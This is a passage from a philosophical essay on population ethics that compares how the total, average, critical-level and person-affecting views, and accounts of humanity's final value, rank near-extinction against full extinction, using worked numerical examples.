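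Answers to direct questions about creating people also count against this reading, though less firmly. In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues asked 157 Americans to imagine a world of one million people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy, then rate how adding one extremely happy person would change it. The average rating was 5.06, on a scale where 4 meant no change and 7 meant much better. This conflicts with neutrality, the view that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse. But Stijn Bruers, who evaluated the paper for The Unjournal, had only weak confidence in the finding because he expects such judgements to depend heavily on which populations people can choose between. Caviola and colleagues also describe a survey by the economist Dean Spears in which only 46 percent of respondents thought a larger population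 with excellent lives was better than a smaller one with equally excellent lives.

Many participants may fit neither reading. Someone can think the loss of future generations is very bad but the deaths of billions of living people are worse. In the preliminary survey, Schubert and colleagues found that people expected the future to be only about as good as the present, and that those who expected a better future thought extinction was worse. A person with modest expectations could consider the whole future and still choose the first gap.

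Several changes to the experiment would help separate these possibilities. Researchers could remind all participants of both the victims and the lost future, then ask how long and how good they expect that future to be and how many times greater one gap is than the other. If most people then moved to the second gap, neglect would better explain their first answers. If people who expected a long and happy future still chose the first gap, they would more likely be expressing a moral view.

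The existential-risk group answered a question close to a direct test. They chose between preventing a catastrophe that kills half of humanity, followed by full recovery and a very long future, and preventing a painless extinction. But even a painless death takes away the rest of a person's life, so a person-affecting view could also support preventing the extinction. A cleaner test would use a voluntary, childless extinction like Kavka's, in which nobody dies early. On a simple person-affecting view, it would then be better to prevent the deaths of half of humanity, while on the total view it would be better to prevent the childless extinction if the lost future was long and good enough.

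## Which theories about the value of future lives support the argument?

Surveys of people's moral views can't settle which view is right. Parfit's argument depends on the premise that future lives count as much as present ones. Philosophers in population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, have proposed rules that accept, weaken or reject this premise. Applying these rules to the same numbers shows how much their conclusions differ.

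Suppose each good year adds one unit to the wellbeing of a life. Everyone alive when the disaster strikes has lived 40 good years and would otherwise live 40 more, so each person killed loses 40 units. Before the disaster, 100 billion people had already lived and died, with an average of 20 units each because so many of them died in childhood. In A, another 10,000 billion people live later, with 80 units each, which is about 80,000 years with a population of 10 billion. In B, the 820,000 survivors live out their 80 years and their descendants rebuild, but 100 billion of the later lives never begin. In C, nobody lives after the disaster. These figures are invented, and they assume the survivors fare much better than they would after a real catastrophe.

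In the table, w is a person's lifetime wellbeing and n is the number of people who ever live. The gaps are in billions of units, except on the average view, where they are in units per person.

| Theory | Value of an outcome | First gap | Second gap | Comparison | Best-known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Sum of w | 8,328 | 792,000 | Second is 95 times the first | Repugnant Conclusion |
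| Average view | Sum of w, divided by n | 0.0387 | 57.9 | Second is about 1,500 times the first | Sadistic Conclusion |
| Critical-level view, with the level at 30 | Sum of (w − 30) | 5,328 | 495,000 | Second is 93 times the first | Sadistic Conclusion |
| Narrow person-affecting view | Sum of w for people alive at the disaster | 328 | 0.0328 | First is 9,999 times the second | Indifference to a good future |
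| Neutrality as incommensurability | Sum of (w − c), for every c from 0 to 100 | No verdict | No verdict | None | "Greedy" neutrality |

In the last row, one outcome is better than another only if it comes out ahead at every value of c.

### Adding, averaging and setting a threshold

The total view supports the survival-first claim by a wide margin. The first gap consists of 328 billion units lost through the deaths and 8,000 billion lost through the missing births. Extinction loses a further 792,000 billion, about 95 times as much as the first gap. This ratio is far below the million that Pettigrew found because he used a future of a billion years rather than 80,000.

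The total view implies the Repugnant Conclusion, which Parfit wanted to avoid. In the units used here, a trillion people with one unit each would be better than ten billion with 80 each. Greaves (2016), in *Extinction risk and population ethics*, still considers the total view arguably the leading theory, because theories that avoid this conclusion tend to have worse problems.

Mogensen argues that the Repugnant Conclusion could matter a great deal to the question of extinction if animals count. Humans displace wildlife, and land vertebrates have declined in number by an average of 28 percent in forty years. If wild animals have lives barely worth living, an Earth without people might hold so many more of them that total wellbeing would be greater than it is with people. Mogensen does not claim that it would be greater, and he has not tried to calculate it.

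He also describes a version of the total view that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion by giving each life two scores, one for higher goods such as scientific understanding and one for simple pleasures. Each score is added up across people, but the second total matters only when the first totals are equal. A life at (100, 0) is therefore better than any number of lives at (0, 1). Likewise, a single life with a little of the higher good outweighs any number of lives at (0, −1). Mogensen suggests that this might let the best human lives outweigh the lives of all factory-farmed chickens, if the chickens' lives are only slightly worse than nothing.

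The average view supports the survival-first claim even more strongly in this example, because the future is much better than the past. If history ends with the disaster, the average life has 21.5 units, compared with 79.4 in A and B. The first gap also shrinks as the future grows, since the same 8.2 billion deaths make less difference to the average. Of the theories in the table, it comes closest to the survival-only claim.

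But the average view makes the importance of extinction depend, strangely, on how well people lived in the past. If the 100 billion people of the past had lived as well as the people of the future, the second gap would fall from 57.9 units to 3, even though extinction would prevent the same lives. Greaves calls a similar problem the Egyptology objection. On the average view, whether having a child today makes the world better depends partly on how many people lived in ancient Egypt and how happy they were.

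Her other objection is that the average view implies the Sadistic Conclusion, that it can be better to add a few people with lives not worth living than to add more people with lives worth living. If ten people have 80 units of welfare each, adding one person at −10 lowers the average to 71.8, while adding ten people at 50 lowers it to 65, so adding the miserable person is better on the average view.

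Counting animals could also change what the average view implies. Mogensen sees some reason to fear that most wild animals have had lives worse than nothing. If so, the average welfare of all creatures so far may be negative, and adding lives that are only slightly bad could raise it. The average view might then support human survival even if future people's lives were, on average, not worth living.

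Variable value theories multiply average wellbeing by a factor that grows with the number of people but eventually levels off. They roughly match the total view when the population is small and the average view when it is large.

A critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount from each life's welfare before adding up the total. If the level is 30, a future life of 80 units counts for 50. Adding a life barely worth living makes the world worse, which is how the view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. It still implies the Sadistic Conclusion, because adding one person at −10 contributes −40, which is better than the −100 contributed by adding ten people at 20.

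The result depends heavily on where the critical level is set. If it is 80, the future lives in the example would add no value, and the first gap would be 9,999 times the second. If it is higher, extinction would be better than B. Mogensen gives the example of a future economy, imagined by the economist Robin Hanson, in which copies of human minds run on computers for a few minutes or hours to do a single task. The total view could rank such a future very highly, but each of these brief lives would probably fall below the critical level and count as a loss.

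### Leaving out people who might never exist

In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, quotes this line and says he shares the intuition behind it. He points out that it deeply shapes public decisions. When safer roads save someone's life, that person may go on to have descendants, whose combined wellbeing is usually far greater than that of the person saved. Yet Broome knows of no economist who has included these descendants when valuing road safety.

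The simplest theory that fits Narveson's line is a narrow person-affecting view that counts only people who are alive now. On this view, both gaps consist only of early deaths. The missing 9,900 billion lives add nothing to the second gap, because the people who would have lived them are not alive now.

The same rule makes the quality of the distant future irrelevant. Greaves compares a "Future Bliss" with a "Future Hell", which differ only in how well people live after everyone now alive has died. Someone who counts only present people has to call them equally good, which Greaves considers a decisive objection to that view.

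It helps very little to also count people who will exist whatever we do. Holden Karnofsky, who has directed large charitable grants, explains why in *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good*, where he splits himself into a utilitarian and a sceptic. The sceptic says that climate change matters because it makes future people's lives worse. The utilitarian answers that a climate policy also changes which people will exist, since small disturbances affect who meets whom and which sperm fertilises which egg. After a few generations, hardly anyone would exist both with and without the policy. A view that counts only people who exist either way would therefore ignore most of the harm climate change does after that.

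### Happy lives and miserable lives

Few people are neutral about creating someone who will suffer terribly, so most people drawn to Narveson's line instead hold the procreation asymmetry, the view that adding a miserable life makes the world worse but adding a happy life does not make it better.

The asymmetry seems to favour extinction. Suppose one in every thousand future people in the example has a life at −10. B would then contain 9.9 billion such lives, with a combined score of −99 billion units. If all the happy future lives score zero, the only offsetting benefit is the 0.0328 billion units the survivors gain by living on. C would then be better than B, even though 99.9 percent of the lives after the disaster are very good. Karnofsky's utilitarian makes the same point about a future with a 99 percent chance of a huge flourishing civilisation and a 1 percent chance of an equally huge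 dystopia. His sceptic does not want to conclude that extinction would be good, but has trouble saying why not.

One response is to treat the asymmetry as a view about what people have to do, rather than about which outcomes are better. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, holds that the suffering in a possible life gives us a reason that can require us not to create it. The happiness in such a life gives us a reason that can make creating it permissible, but can't require us to create it. People may therefore take the ordinary risks of having a child, but they have no duty to have one. This explains why people needn't stop having children, but not how good or bad B and C are.

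Mogensen has a different answer, which applies to the ranking of outcomes. The calculation scores "neutral" as zero, and he argues that people who accept the asymmetry already have good reason not to do that, because of Broome's argument against neutrality.

### Why Broome calls neutrality greedy

The pairs below, which Mogensen uses to present Broome's argument, show the lifetime wellbeing of two hypothetical people, Ann and Ben. The first number is Ann's, the second is Ben's, and a dash means that Ben never exists.

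If adding Ben is neutral at more than one level of wellbeing, "neutral" can't mean that the world with him is exactly as good as the world without him. Otherwise (5, –) would be as good as both (5, 5) and (5, 6), which would make (5, 5) and (5, 6) equally good. But they contain the same people, and (5, 6) is better for Ben and no worse for Ann.

Broome therefore tries a weaker meaning. Two things can be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good. His example is the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between looking after his mother and leaving to fight for the Free French. If worlds with and without Ben are incommensurable, (5, 6) can be better than (5, 5) even though neither is better or worse than (5, –).

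This meaning leads to a different problem:

1. Start with (5, –), where only Ann exists.
2. Add Ben with a modest but good life, which gives (5, 1). By neutrality, (5, 1) is not worse than (5, –).
3. Now compare (5, 1) with (4, 4). The same people exist in both, and (4, 4) has more total wellbeing, equally shared. Most people would agree that (4, 4) is better.
4. If (4, 4) is better than something that is not worse than (5, –), then (4, 4) is not worse than (5, –) either.
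5. But (4, 4) differs from (5, –) in only two ways. Ann is worse off, which is bad, and Ben exists, which is supposedly neutral.

The neutral change has cancelled the harm to Ann, though one would expect a bad change and a neutral change to make things worse overall. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy, because it "is able to swallow up bad things and neutralize them". It can neutralize good things in the same way.

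Broome's main worry is practical. Global warming will kill a great many people, but it will also change how many people are ever born. If that change is large and greedily neutral, he says, we would have to conclude that global warming is probably neutral overall. He finds this conclusion absurd and gives up the intuition as a claim about goodness.

The catastrophe in B is an even starker example. Suppose adding anyone with between 0 and 100 units is neutral. If we set c at 0, A is better than B by 8,328 billion units. If we set it at 100, every missing future life counts as a gain of 20, and B is better by 1,672 billion. Neither is better at every level in the range, so we can't say that B is worse than A, even though 99.99 percent of humanity has died in B. A narrower range ending at 82 would avoid this result, because A would be better at every level in it, but B and C would still be incommensurable.

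### Frick's reply

The philosopher Johann Frick accepts that neutrality is greedy and rejects what he calls the decomposition principle, the idea that a bad change plus a neutral change must be bad. The principle sounds obvious if "neutral" means "adds nothing", but less so if it means "neither better nor worse". Sartre's student might be unable to rank his two options, and he would probably still be unable to if the army's food turned out to be slightly worse, even though worse food is a clear disadvantage.

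This makes greediness easier to understand, but it is still a problem. We can accept that slightly worse food doesn't determine the student's choice and still insist that more than eight billion deaths should determine the choice between A and B.

In later work, which Mogensen also discusses, Frick tries to avoid the conclusion that (4, 4) is not worse than (5, –). He argues that which outcome is better can depend on what else is available:

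- If the only options are (5, –) and (5, 1), then (5, 1) is not worse.
- If the only options are (5, 1) and (4, 4), then (4, 4) is better.
- If the only options are (5, –) and (4, 4), then (5, –) is better.
- If all three are available, (5, 1) is worse than (5, –), because choosing it would be unjust to Ben, who could have had 4.

Broome's argument combines comparisons from different sets of options, so it fails on Frick's new view. The view fits the ordinary thought that having a child who will have a modest life is fine if nothing better is possible, but wrong if we could easily have given the child a better life.

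Mogensen objects that the three outcomes could arise naturally, without anyone choosing between them, and then there would be no options that could make one of them unjust. It would also be odd if (4, 4) were worse than (5, –) when people brought it about but not when nature did. This objection matters for extinction because an asteroid could cause B or C without anyone's choosing it.

Frick's deeper defence of the asymmetry is that our reasons to make people happy depend on their existing. A comparison with promises makes this plausible, since we have reason to keep the promises we make, but no reason to make promises just so that we can keep them. *Against Conditional Beneficence* objects that he confuses a reason that is for the sake of an individual with a reason that applies only if the individual exists. If these are different, we might have reason to create a happy person for that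 person's own sake. Frick's own case for preserving humanity does not depend on such reasons, because he thinks humanity has final value, or value for its own sake.

Mogensen uses the greediness of neutrality to answer the charge that the asymmetry favours extinction. He adds a third person and compares (5, –, –), (5, 1, 1) and (5, −1, 5). (5, −1, 5) is plausibly better than (5, 1, 1), since the second person loses 2 units and the third gains 4. By neutrality, (5, –, –) is not better than (5, 1, 1), so it isn't better than (5, −1, 5) either. Adding a miserable life and a happy life together therefore need not be bad, even on the asymmetry.

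But greediness also makes it hard to say that survival is good. Compare (5, –), (6, 1) and (5, 5). By neutrality, (5, 5) is not better than (5, –). But (5, 5) is better than (6, 1), since it has more wellbeing, equally shared. So (6, 1) can't be better than (5, –), even though Ann gains a unit of wellbeing and Ben's life is worth living. In the same way, if survival had some value apart from the lives it makes possible, adding all those lives might cancel that value.

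Once Broome gives up the range of neutral levels, he is left with at most one. Bykvist (2007) describes the theory Broome builds on it as a critical-level view, with the level set somewhere above that of a life that is merely neutral for the person who lives it. Broome thinks part of the old intuition may survive as a view about responsibility. A couple might make the world better by having a child and still do nothing wrong if they decide not to. Likewise, C could be vastly worse than B without anyone having a duty to have children.

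### McMahan and Roberts on the people who never exist

In *Human Extinction and the Morality of Procreation*, McMahan (2025) asks why some of us believe that extinction would be the worst realistically possible event. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, Roberts (2025) reconstructs McMahan's explanation and argues that it is missing a step.

The explanation starts from a case by the philosopher Jonathan Glover, in which a pill gives everyone alive the best life they could have but makes them infertile, so they are the last generation. In Roberts's version, if everyone takes the pill, existing people have a wellbeing of 10 and nobody comes after them. If many people don't take it, existing people have a wellbeing of 8 and a great many later people have a wellbeing of 10. McMahan thinks it would be worse if everyone took the pill. Since that outcome is better for everyone alive, the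 reason must have something to do with the people who would have lived.

McMahan claims that merely possible people matter for their own sakes, and not only because they would add to a total. He thinks they matter even when we judge an outcome in which they never exist. He also thinks that a person who comes into existence with a good life receives a benefit, although he denies that existing is better for that person than never existing.

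Roberts accepts all three claims but denies that they make extinction worse. McMahan also has to show that missing out on existence counts against an outcome in the same way as losing something during a life, and Roberts thinks it doesn't. Under her loss distinction thesis, a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who bears it exists at some time in that outcome. For example, the loss to a child hit by a car counts against that outcome. Roberts also calls never being conceived a loss for the child, but she gives it no moral weight.

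Her thesis explains the asymmetry. A miserable child's loss counts because the child exists in the outcome where the loss occurs, whereas a happy child who is never conceived bears a loss only in an outcome that doesn't contain the child, so that loss doesn't count. The thesis also avoids Greaves's objection about Future Hell, since the people in that future exist and suffer there. But it leaves the second gap as small as it is on the narrow view, because it counts the losses of everyone who dies in C and not those of the 9,900 billion people who never live.

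McMahan's strongest argument against the asymmetry concerns a distant planet that we could populate with a very large number of people. Most would have good lives, and a much smaller number would have bad ones. If the good lives count for nothing, they can't outweigh the bad ones, and it seems we would have to leave the planet empty. McMahan thinks we should populate it.

Roberts replies that populating the planet is permissible because each possible person has a far better chance of a good life than of a bad one. She compares it to a parent taking a risk for a child when the odds are very good, which can be right even if it turns out badly. This is a reasonable defence of the choice, but she also says that the populated planet, with its minority of miserable people, is a worse outcome than the empty one. The Earth's future will almost certainly contain some miserable people too, so her ranking,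 applied to B and C, implies that extinction would be better than a long and mostly happy future, apart from the loss to the 820,000 survivors. Many people would find this harder to believe than the claim that happy lives count for something.

Roberts, on the other side, asks whether creating twenty happy kittens could make up for abandoning one kitten to a miserable fate, and doubts that any number would be enough. The example is powerful, but it doesn't show that the new kittens' lives have no value. Someone could think that those lives make the world better and still think that they don't excuse abandoning the other kitten.

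She also quotes a dilemma that McMahan raises for himself. If the reason to create happy people is weak, then the reason to prevent extinction is weaker than many of us believe. If it is strong, we have a duty to have children far more often than most of us would accept.

The example suggests that a weak reason might be enough. Suppose the wellbeing of people we create counts for only 1/200 as much as the wellbeing of people who already exist. A child with a life of 80 units would then add only 0.4 units, about as much as five more months of good life for someone alive today, and the ordinary burdens of raising a child could easily outweigh that. But the second gap would be almost 11 times the first, because there are so many future lives. The two gaps would be equal only if the wellbeing of the people we create counted for about 1/2,400 as much.

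This answer requires aggregation, or adding up benefits to different people so that many small ones can outweigh a few large ones. It also leaves part of McMahan's dilemma unresolved. He points out that if our reason to create happy people is weak, so is our reason to create a happier person instead of a less happy one. At a weight of 1/200, the difference between creating someone with 80 units and creating someone else with 40 would matter no more than ten extra weeks of life for a person alive today.

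### How good future lives have to be

Mogensen doesn't think we can be very confident in any single theory, so he looks at what each would imply. The total, average and critical-level views agree in the main example partly because future people in it have such good lives. If their lives were worth 20 units instead of 80, they would still be worth living, but the theories would disagree about whether extinction was bad.

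| Theory | Second gap, future lives at 80 | Second gap, future lives at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 792,000 | 198,000 |
| Average view | 57.9 | −1.5 |
| Critical-level view, with the level at 30 | 495,000 | −99,000 |
| Narrow person-affecting view | 0.0328 | 0.0328 |
| Neutrality as incommensurability | No verdict | No verdict |

A negative number means that C is better than B. On the average view, C is better because the later lives would lower the average slightly from its level after the disaster. On the critical-level view, C is better because each later life would count as a loss of 10 units. Of the theories in this table that give future lives any weight, only the total view implies that extinction is much worse whenever those lives are worth living.

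Prioritarianism, the view that improving a life matters more the worse that life is, leads to a similar conclusion when all future lives are good. But it gives more weight to a life at −80 than to a life at 80, so a future that contains both is worse under prioritarianism than under the total view.

Some egalitarians have another reason to doubt that a long future is good. They think it is bad in itself when some people are worse off than others through no fault of their own, and more births mean more such inequality. If one person has a wellbeing of 10 and another has 20, there is one unequal pair, but with 999 people at 20 there are 999. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has suggested also counting equal pairs as good, and the larger group has 498,501 of those. Mogensen finds it credible that only the unequal pairs count, but he notes that egalitarians usually care about wellbeing too and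 can still think survival better overall.

The potential size of the future also matters much more on the total view than on the average view. If the future in the main example were ten times as long, the second gap would be about ten times as large on the total view, but on the average view it would rise only from 57.9 units to 58.4. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?*, which summarises a chapter by Alexandrie and Eden, traces published cost-effectiveness estimates for work on asteroids, climate change and pandemics to an argument that assumes value rises in proportion to the number of good lives, whenever people live them. Someone who accepts the average view can agree that extinction would be far worse than B, but has no reason to think its badness grows in proportion to the number of future lives lost.

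## Could humanity's survival matter apart from the lives it makes possible?

All the theories compared so far judge extinction by how well individual lives go. But Frick argued in 2017 that humanity also has final value, as great works of art, cultures and wonders of nature do, and that anyone who responds properly to this value will want humanity to last. According to Finneron-Burns in *‘Humanity’*, Frick bases this claim on human capacities including complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, science and a sense of history.

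Wanting something to last is different from wanting more of it. Finneron-Burns gives the example of the Great Sphinx of Giza, which people can value and protect without wishing for a second one. Frick thinks we can likewise value humanity without wanting as many humans as possible. Mogensen notes that most people care whether humanity goes on, but not about having the largest population the Earth could support. Frick's view also fits his sympathy for neutrality, because it doesn't treat the happiness of new people as a reason to create them.

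On this account, B is better than C partly because its 820,000 survivors keep humanity in existence, at least for a while. That part of the second gap doesn't depend on how many descendants they have. This account comes closer than any of the welfare theories to valuing survival as such.

Frick leaves open how strong the reason to preserve humanity is and what sacrifices it could require, and the survival-first claim depends on the answer. Like any other further loss, the loss of this value would have to be worse than about 8.2 billion deaths to make the second gap larger. Someone could think humanity more valuable than any work of art or architecture and still think that losing this value would be far less bad than that many deaths.

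Frick also thinks humanity's value gives us a reason to keep it flourishing, not just to see that it "grimly soldiers on". He allows that if our nearer descendants would have lives not worth living, this would presumably outweigh or cancel that reason. The survivors of B and their children might have such lives for generations.

The account also doesn't make the first gap small, because valuing humanity includes protecting the people who now make it up. Someone who values a forest wouldn't consider it safe after a fire that left one tree in ten thousand. Much of what Frick admires would also be lost in B. For example, if the survivors were a random 0.01 percent of humanity, a language with 10,000 speakers would have about one left.

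### Is it better for a species to last longer?

Part of Frick's argument is a reply to Lenman (2002), who holds in *On becoming extinct* that it doesn't matter, from an abstract, impersonal perspective, when humanity dies out. One of Lenman's examples is the white rhinoceros. We may be glad that white rhinos exist, but we don't think it is better to have more of them at any one time. Lenman asks why we should then think it better for them to be spread over a longer period, given that the species will die out eventually.

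Frick answers that the objection allows for only one response to value, wanting more instances of the valuable thing. We can also cherish, protect or respect what is valuable. A conservationist who protects the last white rhinos is trying to keep the species from disappearing, and needn't care how many rhinos will ever have lived.

In *A good exit*, Handfield agrees with Lenman on this point and imagines two complete histories of our species to test it. In one, a population about the size of New York City's dies out quickly. In the other, a population about as large as that of Swindon, a town in southern England, lasts much longer. Every life in the first history has a counterpart in the second that is neither better nor worse. Handfield sees no reason to prefer either history and concludes that a long existence has no value in itself for a species. He quotes Lenman, who finds "no obvious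 analogue" in the history of a species to the tragedy of a person who dies young.

A defender of Frick can accept Handfield's judgement about the two histories. There may be good reason not to demolish a cathedral even if the universe is no better for each extra century that cathedrals stand. But this defence may not support the survival-first claim, which is about which outcome is better. A reason to cherish humanity might guide our actions without affecting how we rank whole histories. Mogensen thinks a ranking of outcomes could in principle give weight to how long valuable things last, but Frick's argument doesn't establish how much weight to give.

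Finneron-Burns finds it unclear whether Frick's reply is about humanity or individual humans. When he denies that valuing something commits us to wanting more instances of it, she thinks he must mean humans, because there can be only one humanity, even if people live on separate planets. But humans die, so if valuing them gives us no reason to create more, we could value them fully and still let the species end, which Frick has told her he doesn't intend. She compares humanity to a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the old ones.

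The forest comparison seems to support Frick's view as much as it undermines it. A forester has to replace the trees that die but has no reason to plant as many as the soil will hold. Similarly, humanity's final value could give people a reason to have enough children to keep humanity going, but no reason to have more. Finneron-Burns points out that it remains unclear how many would be enough.

### Does humanity deserve to be preserved?

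Mogensen groups Frick with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something better could replace them. Cohen applied this only to things that are valuable overall. He saw no reason to conserve an unjust institution because of its good features, and humanity's record is also mixed. Robert Nozick wrote in 1989 that after the Holocaust it "now would not be a special tragedy if humankind ended". Mogensen takes Nozick to be denying that humanity still merits the sort of protection we might give the Grand Canyon.

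Cohen's attitude could count against humans, because they have destroyed many other valuable things. Mogensen cites research showing that mammal, bird, amphibian and reptile species have died out over the past 500 years at least as fast as species did in the five great mass extinctions.

Nozick's doubt would be even stronger if a war caused outcome B, since the survivors would belong to a species that had just killed nearly all its members. But most survivors, like most victims, would have had no part in starting the war. It is hard to see why what their species had done should make their survival, or their children's, less worth wanting.

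### Fanciullo's series of futures

Fanciullo (2024) argues in *Why prevent human extinction?* that giving humanity any value beyond the welfare of its members creates problems when future lives are bad. He imagines a series of futures. In the first, every life is barely worth living. In each later future, one more life becomes slightly worse, so that it is barely not worth living, until every life is. He compares each future with an extinction in which people stop having children and nobody dies early.

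Suppose there are 1,000 future lives. A good life adds one unit of wellbeing, a bad life subtracts one, and humanity's final value is 200 units. The last two columns of the table give the better outcome with and without this final value.

| Good lives | Bad lives | Total wellbeing | Counting wellbeing only | Adding 200 for humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | Survival | Survival |
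| 500 | 500 | 0 | Equal | Survival |
| 499 | 501 | −2 | Extinction | Survival |
| 400 | 600 | −200 | Extinction | Equal |
| 399 | 601 | −202 | Extinction | Extinction |
| 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 | Extinction | Extinction |

The two views agree at both ends of the series. Fanciullo asks what believers in final value should say about the future with 501 bad lives, and he finds a problem with each answer:

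- **Extinction is better.** Humanity's value might disappear as soon as total wellbeing is negative. It would then decide between survival and extinction only when good and bad lives balance exactly, so all the talk of humanity's value would come down to the quality of one life.
- **Survival is better.** The verdict then has to change somewhere between 501 and 1,000 bad lives. In the table it changes at 600, but only because the example sets humanity's value at 200. A value of 600 would move the change to 800, and Fanciullo sees no principled way to choose.
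- **Neither is better, but they aren't exactly equal.** Parfit said something like this about the genius of Einstein and Bach. Neither was the greater genius, and one more good paper wouldn't have put Einstein ahead. But if 1,000 bad lives are worse than extinction, this relation has to stop somewhere too, and again the stopping point looks arbitrary.

Fanciullo considers the final step, when the last good life disappears, as one non-arbitrary stopping point for the third answer. He rejects it because a single good life among so many bad ones shouldn't make such a difference.

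He objects to the second and third answers because we can't identify the point at which the verdict changes. As he admits, such a point could still exist, so he hasn't shown that humanity lacks final value. Most views that recognise more than one kind of value have the same problem. Nobody can say exactly how much pain a friendship is worth, but few people conclude from this that friendship has no value. Even someone who counts only wellbeing has to decide how much joy makes up for how much suffering before calling a life barely worth living.

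The objection to the first answer works only if future wellbeing is the only other consideration. In Glover's pill case, the last generation also gains something by having no successors. Suppose it gains 500 units and gives up a future of 501 good lives and 499 bad ones. Wellbeing alone then favours the pill by 498 units, but a final value of 1,000 units would reverse the verdict, even if that value disappeared whenever bad lives outnumbered good ones. So this value could matter far more than one life. It would still be odd for all 1,000 units to vanish because two more lives turned out slightly bad. *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025) finds advantages in views that make humanity's value conditional, but ends with an unanswered challenge to them.

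Locating the value of survival in something other than humanity may not help. In *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?*, Clifton considers the idea that extinction is bad because it ends rational activity. He objects that we have reason to make people rational, but not to create more people who would be rational, which adapts Narveson's claim about happiness. This objection has less force against Frick, because he values humanity as a single continuing thing rather than each new instance of reasoning.

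### What the living need from the future

Samuel Scheffler considers how humanity's survival matters to people who are already alive. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks many of us would lose confidence in the point of much of what we do, such as looking for a cure for cancer. Handfield quotes him as saying that we need humanity to have a future for the idea that things matter to keep "a secure place in our conceptual repertoire".

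Handfield expresses this dependence in a simple model. If there are n generations in all, the wellbeing of generation i is

w<sub>i</sub>(n) = p<sub>i</sub> + s<sub>i</sub>(n)

Here p stands for private goods, which a generation produces and enjoys itself, and s for shared goods, which it gets from later generations that carry on its projects. Extinction deprives the last generation of its shared goods. Some generation has to be the last, so Lenman concludes that from an impersonal standpoint the timing "makes no very obvious difference". Handfield replies that delay always benefits the generation that would otherwise have been last. The new last generation can't say that the delay made it worse off, because its members would never have existed without the delay.

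In B, the survivors would provide some of the shared goods the dead had hoped for. They could raise children and pass on songs and recipes, but they probably couldn't run a cancer laboratory. To see how much this could add to the second gap, suppose again that an early death deprives a person of 40 units, and that only the people alive at the disaster benefit from having successors. The second gap would then match the first only if having successors were worth as much to each of them as forty more years of life.

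If the 100 billion people who lived earlier also benefited, about 3 units each would be enough. But Handfield assumes that a project needs to continue for only a limited time after someone's death, so most of those people would not benefit.

Scheffler's later book, *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), adds reasons that don't depend on anyone's particular attachments. According to Fanciullo, these are reasons to extend the chain of generations "under conditions conducive to human flourishing". Outcome B would keep the chain unbroken but might not provide those conditions.

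### Jonas's imperative

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued that people must act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". He based this duty on the idea of humanity, which in his view requires that people exist. He thought future people have no right to be born, so the duty doesn't rest on such a right. He held that individuals may risk their own lives, but that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole.

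The 820,000 survivors would meet Jonas's demand that humanity exist. They might not meet his further demand that human life be "genuine", a word he meant to exclude a degraded remnant. His rule also doesn't imply that the first gap is small. It forbids one kind of gamble, but it doesn't follow that anything short of extinction is acceptable.

Jonas wrote that Achilles was entitled to choose a short and glorious life for himself, but that a generation may not make this choice for later generations. Mogensen shows how an ethics of excellence might support the choice Jonas forbids. If the average level of achievement matters most, a short and brilliant history could be better than one that continues through a long decline. Mogensen also discusses the philosopher Thomas Hurka's principle that the first achievement of a given kind is the most valuable and that repetitions count for less and less.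 On that principle, if the descendants of B's survivors had to rediscover calculus, doing so would add little to humanity's record.

### Unfinished business

*Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019), by Patrick Kaczmarek and SJ Beard, considers a humanity that unanimously decides to cause its own extinction. They argue that this would wrong the people of the past who gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile.

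In their main example, Michael gives part of his liver to a stranger, Jeff, and shortens his own life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. They think Jeff wrongs Michael by wasting the gift, and that humanity would likewise wrong its benefactors by dying out.

Finneron-Burns criticises the argument in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021). She thinks a betrayal of trust requires a prior agreement, and nobody living has an agreement with the dead. If she gave her neighbours a million dollars in the hope that they would start a college fund for their children, they could spend it on a new kitchen without betraying her. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, answer that the neighbours would betray her trust, but may be justified because the college fund could be too much to ask of them. Finneron-Burns also objects that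 the argument assumes people can benefit from being brought into existence. Kaczmarek and Beard accept the assumption, but rest the duty only on the complaints of past people. They ask why so many of us are grateful to those who prevented a nuclear war before we were born, when we might never have existed if it had happened.

They stress that a sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile. On that basis, the survivors of B would preserve part of what earlier people made possible and could restore more by rebuilding. But the catastrophe would first waste a great deal, including the sacrifice of a soldier who died so that his own grandchildren, rather than some survivors on another continent, could live in peace.

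Kaczmarek and Beard also limit the duty by saying that benefactors can't oblige anyone to sacrifice more than they did themselves. The argument is therefore a poor basis for extreme demands on the living, and it doesn't apply where nobody made sacrifices for the future. It adds a reason against extinction, which is enough to answer someone who thinks a unanimous extinction would wrong nobody, but it gives little support to the survival-first claim.

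### What would have to survive?

Frick describes a world in which people live like mayflies, with each generation dying before the next is born and leaving no trace. *Homo sapiens* survives there, but much of what he values about humanity is gone, including its history, its traditions and the relationships between parents and children. Outcome B is different at first, because the survivors remember the old world and could still read its books, but their great-grandchildren might have little more than stories about that world.

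Finneron-Burns describes three further cases in which the species survives but she thinks humanity has ended. In the first, a man and a woman can feed themselves and have children but can't rebuild the population. In the second, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason. In the third, every human life is wretched. She therefore defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing.

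Including flourishing in the definition has the odd result that a sufficiently terrible famine could end humanity before anyone died of it, and a shipment of grain could bring humanity back. It seems more natural to say that humanity would still exist in the wretched world, but in a dreadful state. Frick can say this too, because his reason to preserve humanity can weaken or disappear while humanity still exists.

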